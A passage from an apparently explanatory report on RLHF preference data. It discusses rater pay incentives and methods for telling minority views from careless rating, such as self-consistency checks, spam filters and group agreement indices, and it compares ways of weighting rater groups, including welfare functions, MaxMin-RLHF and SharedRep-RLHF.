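Flat pay is already common, whether raters are paid on submission or earn wages. But staff at the Buenos Aires firm earned a steady salary and still tried to guess what the client wanted. Removing the bonus is therefore not enough if the client's approval still determines who keeps working.

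A developer can reward careful rating without comparing answers to an external answer key. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, propose checking each rater's consistency with herself. In a simple version, she sees some comparisons twice. If she has firm views and takes care 90% of the time, she will give the same answer both times on about 90% of those comparisons, whichever group she belongs to. Someone answering at random will do so on about half. Reversing the order of the two responses the second time catches raters who always choose the first one. The method requires extra ratings, and it can penalize a careful rater who is undecided.

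The same paper finds that, as checks accumulate, pay that rises steadily with measured quality gets closer to the developer's ideal than an all-or-nothing bonus does. Steadily rising pay would also reduce the harm from a bad answer key. In the cutoff example, a $10 bonus for passing the 50-question test is worth $9.62 on average to a majority rater and $1.10 to a minority rater. If the developer instead paid $10 times the share of the rater's answers that match the key, the majority rater would expect $9.50 and the minority rater $8.40.

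Workers have appealed some suspensions with help from outside the platforms. Two student researchers started Turkopticon in 2008 as a site for rating Mechanical Turk's clients, and it became a worker-led organization. Pawloski, one of its organizers, writes that in recent years it helped more than 1,000 people reverse mistaken suspensions. Formal appeal procedures look weaker. One former Outlier worker told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that a suspension lasted three months and ended only because a friendly manager stepped in.

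An appeal about a contested item also needs a reviewer with the power to decide that the answer key is wrong. If the reviewer only checks the rater's answer against the same key, the minority answer will be rejected again. The EU's Platform Work Directive requires member states to adopt rules on employment status and management by algorithm by December 2026, which may strengthen raters' position.

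OpenAI published some of its instructions for InstructGPT. The client in one of the Sofia projects wouldn't let Miceli and colleagues describe its labels, which it considered a strategic advantage. Miceli and colleagues propose a record of who chose the categories, who settled disagreements and whose product the labels served. A developer could publish such a record while keeping individual gold questions secret.

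**Several funders.** If each of $K$ funders exerts an independent pull that averages zero and has standard deviation $t$, and raters are divided equally among them, the expected squared error becomes

$$\frac{t^2}{K} + \frac{s^2}{n}$$

With $t = 5$, moving from one funder to four cuts the first term from 25 to about 6, but it doesn't reduce any pull the funders share. Four AI companies might all prefer raters who tolerate a product's faults, so a useful consortium would include funders with different interests, such as a health service or a disability charity. Mechanical Turk's many clients are a partial precedent, but each bought its own labels and set its own rules.

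An outside body could hire raters for a fixed term, guarantee their pay and decide complaints, while the developer supplied only the material to be rated. The PRISM project, led by university researchers, shows that such a body can collect preference data on a research scale. A commercial supplier is less independent if one developer provides most of its revenue, as Appen's lost contract suggests. Fixed funding for several years would help, but would make it harder for the developer to replace a panel that did poor work.

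Unions have won better pay and job security for some workers. AWU-CWA and TechEquity report that in 2023, pay for people who rated Google's search results rose from as little as $10 an hour to $14. In 2024, Accenture workers who handled Google's help content won a contract with 30 days' notice of layoffs, six weeks of severance pay and a ban on software that tracks keystrokes and mouse movements. These gains make it less risky for workers to disagree, but nobody has shown that they changed any labels. Organizing also has risks, and raters at GlobalLogic allege retaliation for speaking out.

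A union also represents the people who do the rating, who may want longer projects or lighter checks than affected communities would choose.

An advice center that recruits disability claimants for a developer could also handle their payments and complaints. Claimants could then criticize the system without risking income from its developer. The center might itself become cautious about criticizing the system if it relied on a grant from the developer, so the developer should fix the grant before the work begins and not make it depend on what the claimants conclude.

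## Telling a minority view from careless rating

A developer that stops paying raters for agreement still has to find the careless ones. The usual methods compare each rater with the others, so a careful rater with unusual values can look careless. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) cites research in which machine-learning practitioners could not tell minority opinions from noise, and attributes the confusion partly to the word "bias". A rater whose answers lie far from the average is biased in the statistical sense, but not necessarily prejudiced. The average itself may be prejudiced if she belongs to the community a text is about and knows more about it than the other raters.

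### The limits of agreement scores

Suppose raters judge whether each response in a set is acceptable. The majority and the minority agree on 60% of the responses and disagree on the other 40%. Careful raters in both groups report their own view 95% of the time. Two other raters don't read the responses. One clicks at random, and the other always clicks "yes", which matches the majority's view of 80% of the responses. The developer also repeats some questions later and asks others in reverse ("Is this response unacceptable?").

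| Rater | Matches the majority's view | Same answer when the question is repeated | Same view when the question is reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, majority | 95% | 90.5% | 90.5% |
| Careful, minority | 59% | 90.5% | 90.5% |
| Clicks at random | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Always clicks "yes" | 80% | 100% | 0% |

Any agreement cutoff that removes the rater who always clicks "yes" also removes the careful rater with the minority view. Asking the same question twice catches only the rater who clicks at random. Asking a question and then its reverse catches both careless raters, and it treats the careful majority and minority raters alike.

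### What spam filters remove

To measure the problem in real data, *Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) used datasets whose creators had identified spammers but kept their answers. Only two of the 22 datasets considered qualified. In one, the smaller part of the DICES chatbot-safety data, 19 of the 123 raters (15%) were spammers. In the other, a survey that asked Mechanical Turk workers 16 questions about their work on a seven-point scale, 40 of the 207 respondents (19%) were spammers.

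The researchers scored every rater with three common filters:

- MACE is a statistical model in which each item has one correct answer. A rater gives that answer with some probability, called her competence, and otherwise answers from a personal spamming habit. The model estimates the correct answers and everyone's competence together.
- CrowdTruth multiplies a rater's agreement with other raters by her agreement with the combined answer, and counts disagreement on ambiguous items less.
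- Cohen's kappa, averaged over all the other raters, measures how far a rater agrees with them beyond chance.

All three can mistake a dissenter for a spammer. MACE, for example, allows only one correct answer per item, so if it accepts the majority's answer on a contested item, it attributes a minority rater's different answer to spamming.

Fleisig and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring raters a few at a time and checked how many people each filter classified correctly. Classifying everyone as honest would be correct for about 85% of the DICES raters and 81% of the survey respondents. No filter was more accurate than that on the survey. On DICES, MACE and kappa were more accurate only when they removed fewer than 10% of raters, and they were most accurate at 2% to 4%.

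The researchers also measured how far the average answer to each item, after filtering, was from the average among the genuine raters, which they treated as the truth. On the survey, this error changed little until a filter had removed about 5% of raters, and then it grew. On DICES, it grew fastest with CrowdTruth. Fleisig and colleagues conclude that developers should remove fewer than 5% of raters with such filters, because beyond that point all three filters eventually move the averages away from the truth. This happened even though 15% to 19% of the raters were spammers. The filters also tended to narrow the range of opinion, CrowdTruth most of all.

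The filters failed partly because real spammers don't behave as the filters' designers expected. Most gave answers that looked like everyone else's, and those who stood out were less random than honest raters because they kept giving the same answer. The researchers also tested the filters by adding simulated spammers. All three filters worked well against spammers who answered at random. Against those who always gave the most common answer, CrowdTruth and kappa did worse than removing nobody. MACE caught these spammers perfectly on DICES but failed on the survey, where the most common answer varied little from question to question.

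The 5% figure comes from only two datasets, neither of which contains preference comparisons, so developers shouldn't assume it holds for other data. The datasets' creators identified spammers through attention checks, other records and manual review, and may have misjudged some people. Fleisig and colleagues tested only filters that use the ratings themselves. They suggest that adding other information, such as how long a rater spent, would help.

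### Ratings that express no preference

Keeping nearly everyone is also risky, because an honest rater may have no view to report. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people gave nearly unrelated answers when asked the same political question months apart. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that ratings used in RLHF contain many non-attitudes, and that developers should check whether an answer expresses a preference before deciding how to combine it with others.

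Some of their evidence comes from PRISM, whose participants occasionally scored the same exchange more than once. One person gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which a participant's scores for an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points. They sorted them by content:

| Explanation | Cases | Example |
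|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: no plausible basis for a preference | 25 | The greeting above |
| Constructed preference: a judgment made on the spot, which depends on what comes to mind | 14 | A neutral answer about whether a celebrity is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact: the rater seems to have misread the task | 4 | A reply that only repeated the user's question, scored 47 and 1 |
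| Real but unsettled value | 1 | A political judgment, scored 63 and 85 |

These categories depend on how the researchers interpreted each exchange. They also cover only cases chosen for being inconsistent, so they don't show that most PRISM scores are meaningless.

The other evidence comes from *PluriHarms* (2026), a dataset in which 100 US raters scored how harmful prompts were, from 0 to 100. Three pairs of prompts made the same request in different words. Raters scored the two versions within 15 points 71% of the time, but their scores differed by more than 30 points 17% of the time. One person gave 100 to one version of a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor and 0 to the other version.

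Ghafouri and colleagues then asked whether inconsistency affects the combined result. They divided the prompts into harm themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and computed for each rater

$$\text{inconsistency} = \frac{\text{variance of her ratings within a theme}}{\text{variance expected in random sets of her own ratings}}$$

A ratio near 1 means that knowing a prompt's theme doesn't help predict how a rater will rate it. Most raters averaged below 1. The more consistent half gave harm scores about 13 points higher than the other half. The paper reports that for 18.6% of prompts, filtering out the inconsistent raters flips the majority's verdict on whether the prompt is harmful.

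The 18.6% figure should be read with care. In the simulation behind it, the researchers repeatedly drew panels of five. Drawing only from the consistent half, rather than from everyone, flipped the verdict on 17 of PluriHarms' 150 prompts, or 11%. Drawing only from the inconsistent half flipped it on 11 prompts. Only the sum of the two counts comes close to 18.6%.

The ratio may also penalize careful judgment, because prompts within a theme are not all equally harmful. A rater who scores a request for a graphic story of animal cruelty at 90 and a milder one at 20 has high variance within the theme, while a rater who scores both at 95 has almost none. Removing the "inconsistent" half could therefore remove people who draw distinctions or are more permissive, and some of the flips may reflect the loss of their views. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering on this measure would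 produce a better reward model.

### Testing raters against themselves

The two papers are compatible if a developer checks whether each rater's own answers are consistent, as in the repeated-comparison check for setting pay. Disagreeing with other people is poor evidence of carelessness, but giving different answers to the same question is better evidence that a rater had no settled view or wasn't paying attention.

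Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) make this idea precise in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* An even split in anonymous choices could come from two firm camps or from raters choosing at random. They add a third explanation, that people may have no preference and choose only because the form requires it. No amount of anonymous data can distinguish the three.

Asking the same person twice separates lasting disagreement from the rest. Let $p_i$ be the probability that rater $i$ picks A, and $\bar p$ the average over raters. Two different raters, chosen at random, disagree with probability $2\bar p(1-\bar p)$. One rater disagrees with herself with an average probability of $\mathbb{E}[2p_i(1-p_i)]$. Subtracting gives

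$$D_{\text{between}} - D_{\text{within}} = 2\,\mathrm{Var}(p_i)$$

The right-hand side is zero when everyone has the same chance of picking A, and grows as raters' lasting preferences diverge.

This resolves the ambiguity in the earlier 70/30 example, where 66% of pooled choices favored A. The table compares a real minority with a uniform crowd.

| Who produced the 66% | Two raters disagree | One rater disagrees with herself | Difference |
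|---|---|---|---|
| 70% pick A with probability 0.9, 30% with probability 0.1 | 45% | 18% | 27 points |
| Everyone picks A with probability 0.66 | 45% | 45% | 0 |

When 200 raters answer the question twice, the self-disagreement rate has a margin of error of five to seven points, which is small enough to tell these cases apart. Repeating the question can't separate raters who have no preference from erratic ones, so the developer also has to offer a "no preference" option. Saravanan and colleagues confirmed their results only on simulated data, and they warn that lasting disagreement need not reflect a difference in values. Someone who always clicks "yes" never disagrees with herself and would count as a firm dissenter, so the developer should reverse some of the repeated questions.

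Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 others in between, so that each person answers 15 to 20 items twice. At 50 cents a rating, 500 repeats would add $250 to a $5,000 project. Suppose the developer requires matching answers on at least 14 of 20 repeats. Careful raters who give the same answer on 90.5% of repeats would pass 99.8% of the time, whichever group they belong to, while random clickers would pass 6% of the time. In the earlier example, an equally careful minority rater passed a 50-question gold test with contested items only 11% of the time.

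There is also some evidence that this kind of screening would not disproportionately affect any one demographic group. Ghafouri and colleagues found that raters' race, gender, age, politics and religion explained little or none of their inconsistency. The PluriHarms analysis had only 97 raters, so it could have missed small differences.

If many careful raters each give inconsistent answers to the same item, they may be torn between two good answers, and the developer should reword the item or give it less weight instead of removing the raters. Two raters may also understand "helpful" differently, one as "informative" and the other as "comforting". Each will apply her own meaning every time, so the developer can't detect the difference by checking self-consistency but can by interviewing them.

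Repeats might also miss a bias that affects everyone. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, hypothesize that stressful working conditions could shift many raters' judgments in the same direction, but they have no data on it yet. If they are right, repeats within one stressful week would look consistent, which is a reason to spread them over a longer period.

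Developers can also look for signs of care that don't depend on the answer itself:

- Raters can mark the words that led to their judgment. In HateXplain, a dataset of online posts rated for hate speech, three raters labeled each post and highlighted the words that justified the label. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) compared these highlights on disputed posts. Pairs who chose different labels shared 59% of the words that either had highlighted, and pairs who chose the same label shared 57%, which is not a significant difference. Careless misreading would probably have produced less overlap among those who disagreed. The data can't show whether the remaining disagreement was cultural or personal.
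- Errors can change over time. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) examined labels for political texts in Setswana, a language of southern Africa. Raters confused "negative" with "neutral" at a steady rate throughout, which fits the indirect way that speakers criticize politicians. In the later batches they began to confuse all the labels with one another, which suggests that they were working on autopilot.

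### Testing for a cohesive minority

Once a developer has some confidence that raters are careful, it can ask whether the dissenters form a group. Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, compare how much a group's members agree with one another and how much they agree with everyone else:

$$\text{group association index} = \frac{\text{agreement within the group}}{\text{agreement between the group and others}}$$

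A value near 1 means membership makes little difference. A value well above 1 suggests a shared perspective, and a value below 1 means members agree more with outsiders than with each other. Either kind of agreement alone would be misleading, because members may agree closely on a task that everyone finds easy.

In this small invented example, eight careful raters say whether six responses are acceptable.

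| Rater | Group | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| 2 | Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 3 | Majority | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| 4 | Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| 5 | Majority | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| 6 | Minority | Yes | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| 7 | Minority | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
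| 8 | Minority | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |

The three minority raters form three pairs, which gives 18 pairs of answers over the six responses. Of these, 14 (78%) match. Pairing each minority rater with each majority rater gives 90 pairs of answers, of which 31 (34%) match. The index is 0.78/0.34, or about 2.3. A filter based on average agreement with all other raters would remove rater 7 first, because her average is only 36%, though she agrees with her own group on most items.

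An index of 2.3 could still be luck in so small a sample. Ordinary significance tests treat every rating as independent, but ratings from the same person are not. A permutation test avoids this problem:

1. Keep every rater's answers as they are.
2. Shuffle the group labels among the raters, so that some other three people count as the minority.
3. Compute the index again.
4. Repeat many times, and count how often the shuffled index is at least as high as the real one.

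There are only 56 ways to choose three people from eight, so the developer can try them all. The true grouping gives the highest index, and the next highest is 1.9. The probability that the true grouping would rank first by chance is therefore 1 in 56, or 1.8%.

Testing many groups makes false alarms likely. With the 30 combinations of gender, age and ethnicity from the earlier quota example, a 5% threshold would produce 1.5 false alarms on average even if no group differed. Prabhakaran and colleagues therefore also report results after the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the groups that pass. If only one of the 30 groups stood out, the probability of its result arising by chance would have to be below about 0.17%, and a sample of eight raters is too small to ever reach that. Real analyses also use agreement measures that correct for chance,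 because two people who each accept 90% of responses at random will agree 82% of the time.

A developer who has identified groups among the raters can judge each rater's care by the standard of that rater's own group. Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, changed MACE so that every item has a separate correct answer for each group. They simulated 150 raters, split 80/20 between a majority and a minority, with five ratings per item and varying amounts of spam. NUTMEG's competence estimates correlated with the raters' true competence at 0.81 on average, compared with 0.58 for MACE. It recovered the minority's answers less accurately than the majority's, because some items had few minority raters. The model also treats everyone in a group as holding the same view, so it can mistake a dissenter within the minority for a spammer.

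### Demographic groups and discovered groups

GRASP and NUTMEG both require information about which group each rater belongs to. Traits collected by questionnaire, such as age, gender and ethnicity, often predict ratings poorly. Fleisig and colleagues (2024) review several studies of this. One found that gender, age, education and sexual orientation, taken separately, did little to predict disagreement about hate speech. Another found that race mattered for the same task but gender and education did not, while raters' social media use and their opinion of online toxicity helped a great deal with prediction. Combinations of traits can still matter when the individual traits don't. Prabhakaran and colleagues cite a study of chatbot safety in which ratings differed little by race or by gender alone but did differ between groups defined by both.

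The alternative is to use the ratings to find groups of raters. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) clusters raters by how often they agree. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, use expectation-maximization, a standard method for sorting data into hidden types. The developer chooses a number of types $K$, starts with one copy of the language model for each, and then alternates between two steps.

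In the first step, the method estimates the probability $\gamma_{ik}$ that rater $i$ belongs to type $k$, given all her choices $c_{i1}, c_{i2}, \dots$:

$$\gamma_{ik} = \frac{\eta_k \prod_j P_k(c_{ij})}{\sum_{l=1}^{K} \eta_l \prod_j P_l(c_{ij})}$$

Here $\eta_k$ is the type's current estimated share of raters, and $P_k(c_{ij})$ is the probability that the type's model assigns to the rater's choice. In the second step, each type's share becomes the average of its $\gamma_{ik}$, and its model trains on all raters' choices, weighted by $\gamma_{ik}$. The steps repeat until the groups stop changing.

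For example, suppose two types make up 80% and 20% of raters, and raters of each type make that type's typical choice on contested pairs 80% of the time. A rater who makes one choice typical of the minority has a 50% chance of belonging to it. If four of her five choices are typical of the minority, the chance is 94%. The method therefore requires several choices from each person.

Chidambaram and colleagues tested the method on simulated raters built from opinion polls in Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan. The method did not use the raters' countries, yet its models predicted British choices correctly 71.0% of the time, compared with 68.1% for one pooled model. British raters were the smallest group, at 15% of the total. Accuracy also rose for Pakistan but fell slightly for Indonesia and Mexico, so the average gain was only half a percentage point.

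The groups that a clustering method finds can depend on its starting point and on the chosen number of types, and people's values may vary gradually instead of falling into types. People who always click "yes" agree perfectly with one another, so the method could present them as a cohesive minority. A developer can't validate a cluster by running the permutation test on the same ratings that produced it, because the cluster was selected for its internal agreement. The developer should find groups using some items and test them on others.

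Which kind of group is better depends on what the developer needs it for. A group discovered in the ratings may predict them more accurately, but it has no name, its members don't recognize it as a group, and there is no organization to consult. A developer that wants to know what deaf people think has to ask deaf people, even if they disagree among themselves. It can then look for clusters within their answers to avoid treating the average as everyone's view.

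### Why three choices can reveal more than two

No method can find hidden groups when each rater supplies only one choice between two responses. Chidambaram and colleagues prove this with two equally large groups that have exactly opposite preferences. If one group prefers A to B by some amount $z$, its members choose A with probability $\sigma(z)$ and the others with probability $\sigma(-z)$. These probabilities add up to 1, so the pooled result is 50/50 for every pair, the same as if no rater had a preference.

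Asking each person to pick a favorite from three responses can break the tie. Suppose one group values A, B and C at 2, 0 and −2, and the other at −2, 0 and 2. In the Bradley-Terry model extended to three options, each person chooses a response with probability proportional to $e$ raised to its value.

| Population | A against B | A against C | Favorite is A | Favorite is B | Favorite is C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
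| Two opposed groups | 50% | 50% | 44% | 12% | 44% |
| Nobody has a preference | 50% | 50% | 33% | 33% | 33% |

Raters in opposed groups rarely choose the compromise first, but this pattern is visible only when they choose among all three responses at once. More generally, Chidambaram and colleagues apply a theorem from economics to show that single choices among three or more responses can identify the whole distribution of preferences. The theorem requires unlimited raters, responses that vary enough, and no link between a rater's type and the items she sees. It also assumes that the value a person places on a response is a weighted sum of known features, which may be a poor description of how people judge text.

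Their experiment suggests that offering three options instead of two brings a modest practical gain. They simulated people of three personality types, two of them exact opposites, and each person made one choice. Adding the third option raised accuracy for the opposed types from 52% to 58% and from 55% to 58%, but lowered it for the remaining type from 65% to 63%. Models trained on far more data, with the true types known, reached 71% to 77%.

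A developer can also learn an individual's preferences from many varied two-way choices, but under the same assumptions it needs at least as many choices as the reward model has features. Shirali and colleagues found that two linked choices per rater are enough to estimate how much values vary, but those choices don't reveal which groups exist.

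## Giving groups different weights

A developer that knows which group each rater belongs to can choose how much each group's judgments count. If the developer pools all the judgments without choosing weights, each group's weight defaults to its share of the comparisons.

### Correcting a sample to population shares

The mildest use of weights repairs an unbalanced sample. Suppose a minority makes up 20% of the population but supplied only 10% of the comparisons. Dividing population share by sample share gives each of its comparisons a weight of 2, and every other comparison a weight of 0.89. The developer then fits one reward model as usual, multiplying each comparison's term by the weight $w_{g(i)}$ of the group that supplied it:

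$$\hat r = \arg\max_r \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_{g(i)} \log \sigma\big(r(x_i,y_{w,i}) - r(x_i,y_{l,i})\big)$$

If the majority prefers A with probability 0.9 and the minority with probability 0.1, the correction lowers the pooled rate for A from 0.82 to 0.74 and the score gap from 1.52 to 1.05. With a drift penalty of 0.1, the trained model gives A more than 99.99% of the time with or without the correction. The corrected average describes the population better, but the majority's preference still prevails if the minority is outvoted at its true share.

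The developer also has to decide which population to match. A model that helps officials decide benefit claims has a few thousand users but affects perhaps millions of claimants, and matching the users would produce very different weights from matching the claimants.

A common shortcut is to weight each comparison by the inverse of its group's sample size, which gives every group the same total weight regardless of its population. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) tested this in simulations with two groups. The weighting helped when one group had supplied less data than the other. It changed nothing when the groups had different preferences but had supplied equal amounts of data, because every comparison then got the same weight.

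### Weighting a group beyond its share

A developer might give a group more than its population share because its members are more affected by the outcome or because they know more about the question. In the three-response example, let each minority rater count as much as several majority raters. The average values become:

| Each minority rater counts | Minority's total weight | A | B | C | Highest |
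|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 time | 20% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | A |
| 2 times | 33% | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.33 | A |
| 2.67 times | 40% | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.40 | A and B tie |
| 4 times | 50% | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.50 | B |
| 6 times | 60% | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.60 | B and C tie |
| 8 times | 67% | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.67 | C |

The average favors A if each minority rater counts less than about 2.7 times as much as a majority rater, B from there up to 6 times, and C above that. Giving the two groups equal total weight falls in the middle of B's range.

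The table assumes that the developer knows each group's values. If the developer only multiplies the minority's comparisons by a weight and fits a single reward model, the compromise, B, never wins. That model ranks responses by Borda count. When raters always choose the response they value more, B beats A only among the minority and beats C only among the majority, so B's count is 0.5 at every weight. A wins until each minority rater counts four times, and C wins after that. To find a response like B, the developer usually has to estimate each group's values separately.

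The argument from stakes applies most clearly when the data record only people's choices, not how much the outcomes matter to them. If low-income students need to hear about the Pell Grant and other users would merely prefer not to hear about it, giving the students more weight can make up for that missing information. But if the developer has already measured how much each outcome matters to each group, an extra weight for stakes counts the same thing twice. The extra weight would then need a different justification, such as giving priority to people who are already badly off.

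For questions of fact, the argument from knowledge leads to a specific weight. If raters make independent errors and each is right with probability $p$, the best weight for a vote is $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. Suppose members of a community correctly judge whether a phrase is an insult 80% of the time and outsiders 60%. The weights are 1.39 and 0.41, so a member counts 3.4 times as much as an outsider and can outvote three of them but not four. If outsiders tend to make the same mistakes, their errors are not independent, and additional outsiders should count for less. The argument does not justify a higher weight on questions where members know no more than anyone else.

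### From the average to the worst-off group

Fixed weights ignore how well each group is already doing. Economists use a family of welfare functions that takes this into account, and Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, apply it to preference data. If group $g$ has population share $s_g$ and receives value $u_g$, welfare is

$$W = \sum_g s_g\, h_\rho(u_g)$$

Here $h_\rho(u)$ is $u^\rho/\rho$, except at $\rho = 0$, where it is the logarithm of $u$. The parameter $\rho$, which is at most 1, sets how strongly the rule favors people who are doing badly. At $\rho = 1$, welfare is the ordinary average. At $\rho = 0$, it is Nash welfare, which ranks outcomes by the product of everyone's values. As $\rho$ becomes very negative, the rule approaches max-min, which ranks outcomes by the lowest value.

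If the model must always give the same response, every $\rho$ above about 0.44 selects A in the example, and every lower one selects B. Language models can also mix responses, giving A to some users and B to others. With no drift penalty, the best mixtures are:

| $\rho$ | Share of A | Share of B | Majority's average value | Minority's average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (average) | 100% | 0% | 1.00 | 0.00 |
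| 0.5 | 79% | 21% | 0.91 | 0.13 |
| 0 (Nash) | 50% | 50% | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| −1 | 28% | 72% | 0.71 | 0.43 |
| −5 | 10% | 90% | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| Very negative (max-min) | 0% | 100% | 0.60 | 0.60 |

C never appears, because B gives the minority most of what C would at a much lower cost to the majority.

Each rule acts like a weighted average in which a small gain for someone at value $u$ counts in proportion to $u^{\rho-1}$. Under Nash welfare, with the majority at 0.8 and the minority at 0.3, a minority member's gain counts $0.8/0.3$ or 2.67 times as much, which is the fixed weight at which A and B tie. Unlike a fixed weight, the minority's weight under these rules falls as its situation improves.

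*TriAlign* (2026) adds a Nash term to the ordinary average when training a language model for $m$ social groups. With $R_i$ as the return to group $i$, its objective is the expected value of

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big(R_i + \lambda \log(R_i + \epsilon)\big)$$

With $\lambda = 1$ and a negligible $\epsilon$, a gain for a group whose return is 0.1 counts about five times as much as the same gain for a group at 0.8. The constant $\epsilon$ keeps the logarithm finite at zero, but its size can affect the outcome. In the three-response example, Nash welfare ranks B above A because A is worth nothing to the minority. If the developer adds 0.5 to every value before taking logarithms, A ranks higher.

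### Training for the worst-off group

Chakraborty and colleagues proposed max-min training as a response to the losses that a single reward model imposes on minorities. Their method, MaxMin-RLHF, works as follows:

1. Sort the raters into groups by expectation-maximization, assigning each rater wholly to one group instead of by probability. This also produces a reward model for each group.
2. Estimate how much reward each group gets from the language model's current responses, and find the group with the lowest.
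3. Update the language model to raise that group's reward, minus the usual drift penalty.
4. Repeat the last two steps until training ends.

In symbols, the aim is

$$\max_\pi \min_u \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r_u(x,y)\big] - \tau D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Suppose the three responses start out equally likely, so each group's average value is 0.53. An update for the minority makes C much more common, which leaves the majority worst off, so the next update favors A. B is worth 0.6 to both groups, slightly above their average, so both kinds of update make it more likely, and it gradually displaces the other two.

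In the movie-review test with an 80% majority, Chakraborty and colleagues found that max-min training produced reviews that were both positive and short, which pooled training had failed to do. They ran larger tests with Tulu2-7B, an open language model, and three pairs of opposed user groups simulated by GPT-4. The clustering step sorted all the users correctly within four rounds. GPT-4 then judged how often each trained model's answers were better than the original model's.

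| Pair of groups | Max-min training | Pooled, equal groups | Pooled, ten to one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | 57.5% and 60.0% | 56.0% and 52.0% | 55.1% and 45.1% |
| Pair 2 | 54.5% and 56.0% | 53.7% and 54.0% | 54.0% and 46.0% |
| Pair 3 | 57.8% and 55.6% | 55.9% and 52.6% | 56.0% and 45.0% |

In each cell, the second figure is for the group that was the minority in the ten-to-one mixture. That group did better with max-min training in every pair, with no clear loss to the other group. However, the clustering used evenly divided users, so the fairest comparison is probably with the pooled model for equal groups, over which the minority group's gain is 2 to 8 points. With only 50 test prompts, a single win rate has a margin of error of about 14 points. The simulated groups were also unusually easy to separate, and the same model simulated the raters and judged the results.

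### When a minority supplies few comparisons

Max-min training needs an accurate reward model for the worst-off group, but a small group provides little data to train one. In *SharedRep-RLHF*, published at the AI conference AAAI, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2026) identify this as the method's main weakness. They repeated the movie-review experiment with minorities of different sizes. The minority's scores fell as its share of the data shrank, and they came close to the majority's only once that share reached about 20%.

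Their remedy is to learn from everyone what people might care about, and from each group only how much it cares. A standard reward model computes a score from a long list of features $\phi(x,y)$, with a separate weight for each feature. SharedRep-RLHF instead uses

$$r_u(x,y) = \phi(x,y)^\top B\, w_u$$

The matrix $B$ combines the features into a few shared traits, such as brevity or correctness, and all the raters' comparisons help to fit it. Only the weights on those traits, $w_u$, are specific to group $u$. With 1,000 features and 16 traits, a minority's comparisons have to determine 16 numbers instead of 1,000. Max-min training then proceeds as before.

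Mukherjee and colleagues tested this on movie reviews and grade-school math problems. For the reviews, both groups liked brevity, and the minority also wanted a positive tone. For the math problems, both valued a correct answer, but the majority wanted it short and the minority wanted a step-by-step explanation in the form of guiding questions. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the trained model's answer suited the minority better than that of a model trained on the groups' true rewards.

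| Task | Minority's share | Ordinary max-min | SharedRep-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 1% | 21.4% | 25.3% |
| Reviews | 5% | 25.2% | 26.0% |
| Reviews | 10% | 28.3% | 31.8% |
| Reviews | 20% | 24.0% | 31.5% |
| Math | 1% | 19.9% | 29.7% |
| Math | 5% | 4.9% | 25.3% |
| Math | 10% | 11.4% | 28.9% |
| Math | 15% | 30.5% | 24.9% |
| Math | 20% | 31.7% | 22.8% |

The published abstract reports a gain of "up to 20%" in win rate. This is the 20-point difference for math when the minority's share was 5%, where ordinary max-min training had by far its worst result. On the same task, ordinary max-min did better once the minority reached 15%, presumably because it then had enough data and the shared traits became a restriction. It also did better at 1% than at 5%, which suggests that some of the variation was due to chance in training.

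The advantage also depends on the groups having something in common, which the experiments guaranteed. In the theory behind the method, the bound on every group's error depends on the size of the whole dataset. That bound can't hold for a group with no comparisons, because there would be no data from which to estimate its mix of traits, so it is probably too optimistic for very small groups.

### Adjusting the weights during training

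Ramesh and colleagues build a similar idea into direct preference optimization. Their method, group robust preference optimization, keeps a running weight $\alpha_g$ for each group and raises it when the model predicts that group's choices badly:

$$\alpha_g \leftarrow \frac{\alpha_g\, e^{\eta\, \ell_g}}{\sum_k \alpha_k\, e^{\eta\, \ell_k}}$$

Here $\ell_g$ is the group's current prediction error, or loss, and $\eta$ sets how quickly the weights move. With $\eta = 1$, two groups that start with equal weights and have losses of 0.9 and 0.4 would move to weights of 62% and 38%. After five rounds with the same losses, the weights would be 92% and 8%. The model also sees a label for the rater's group in the prompt, so it can learn different answers for different groups.

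The team tested a version of the method with Gemma-2B, a small open model, on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. This version improved accuracy for the worst-predicted country and narrowed the gaps between countries. The two countries that gained weight were those the model had predicted badly before this stage of training.

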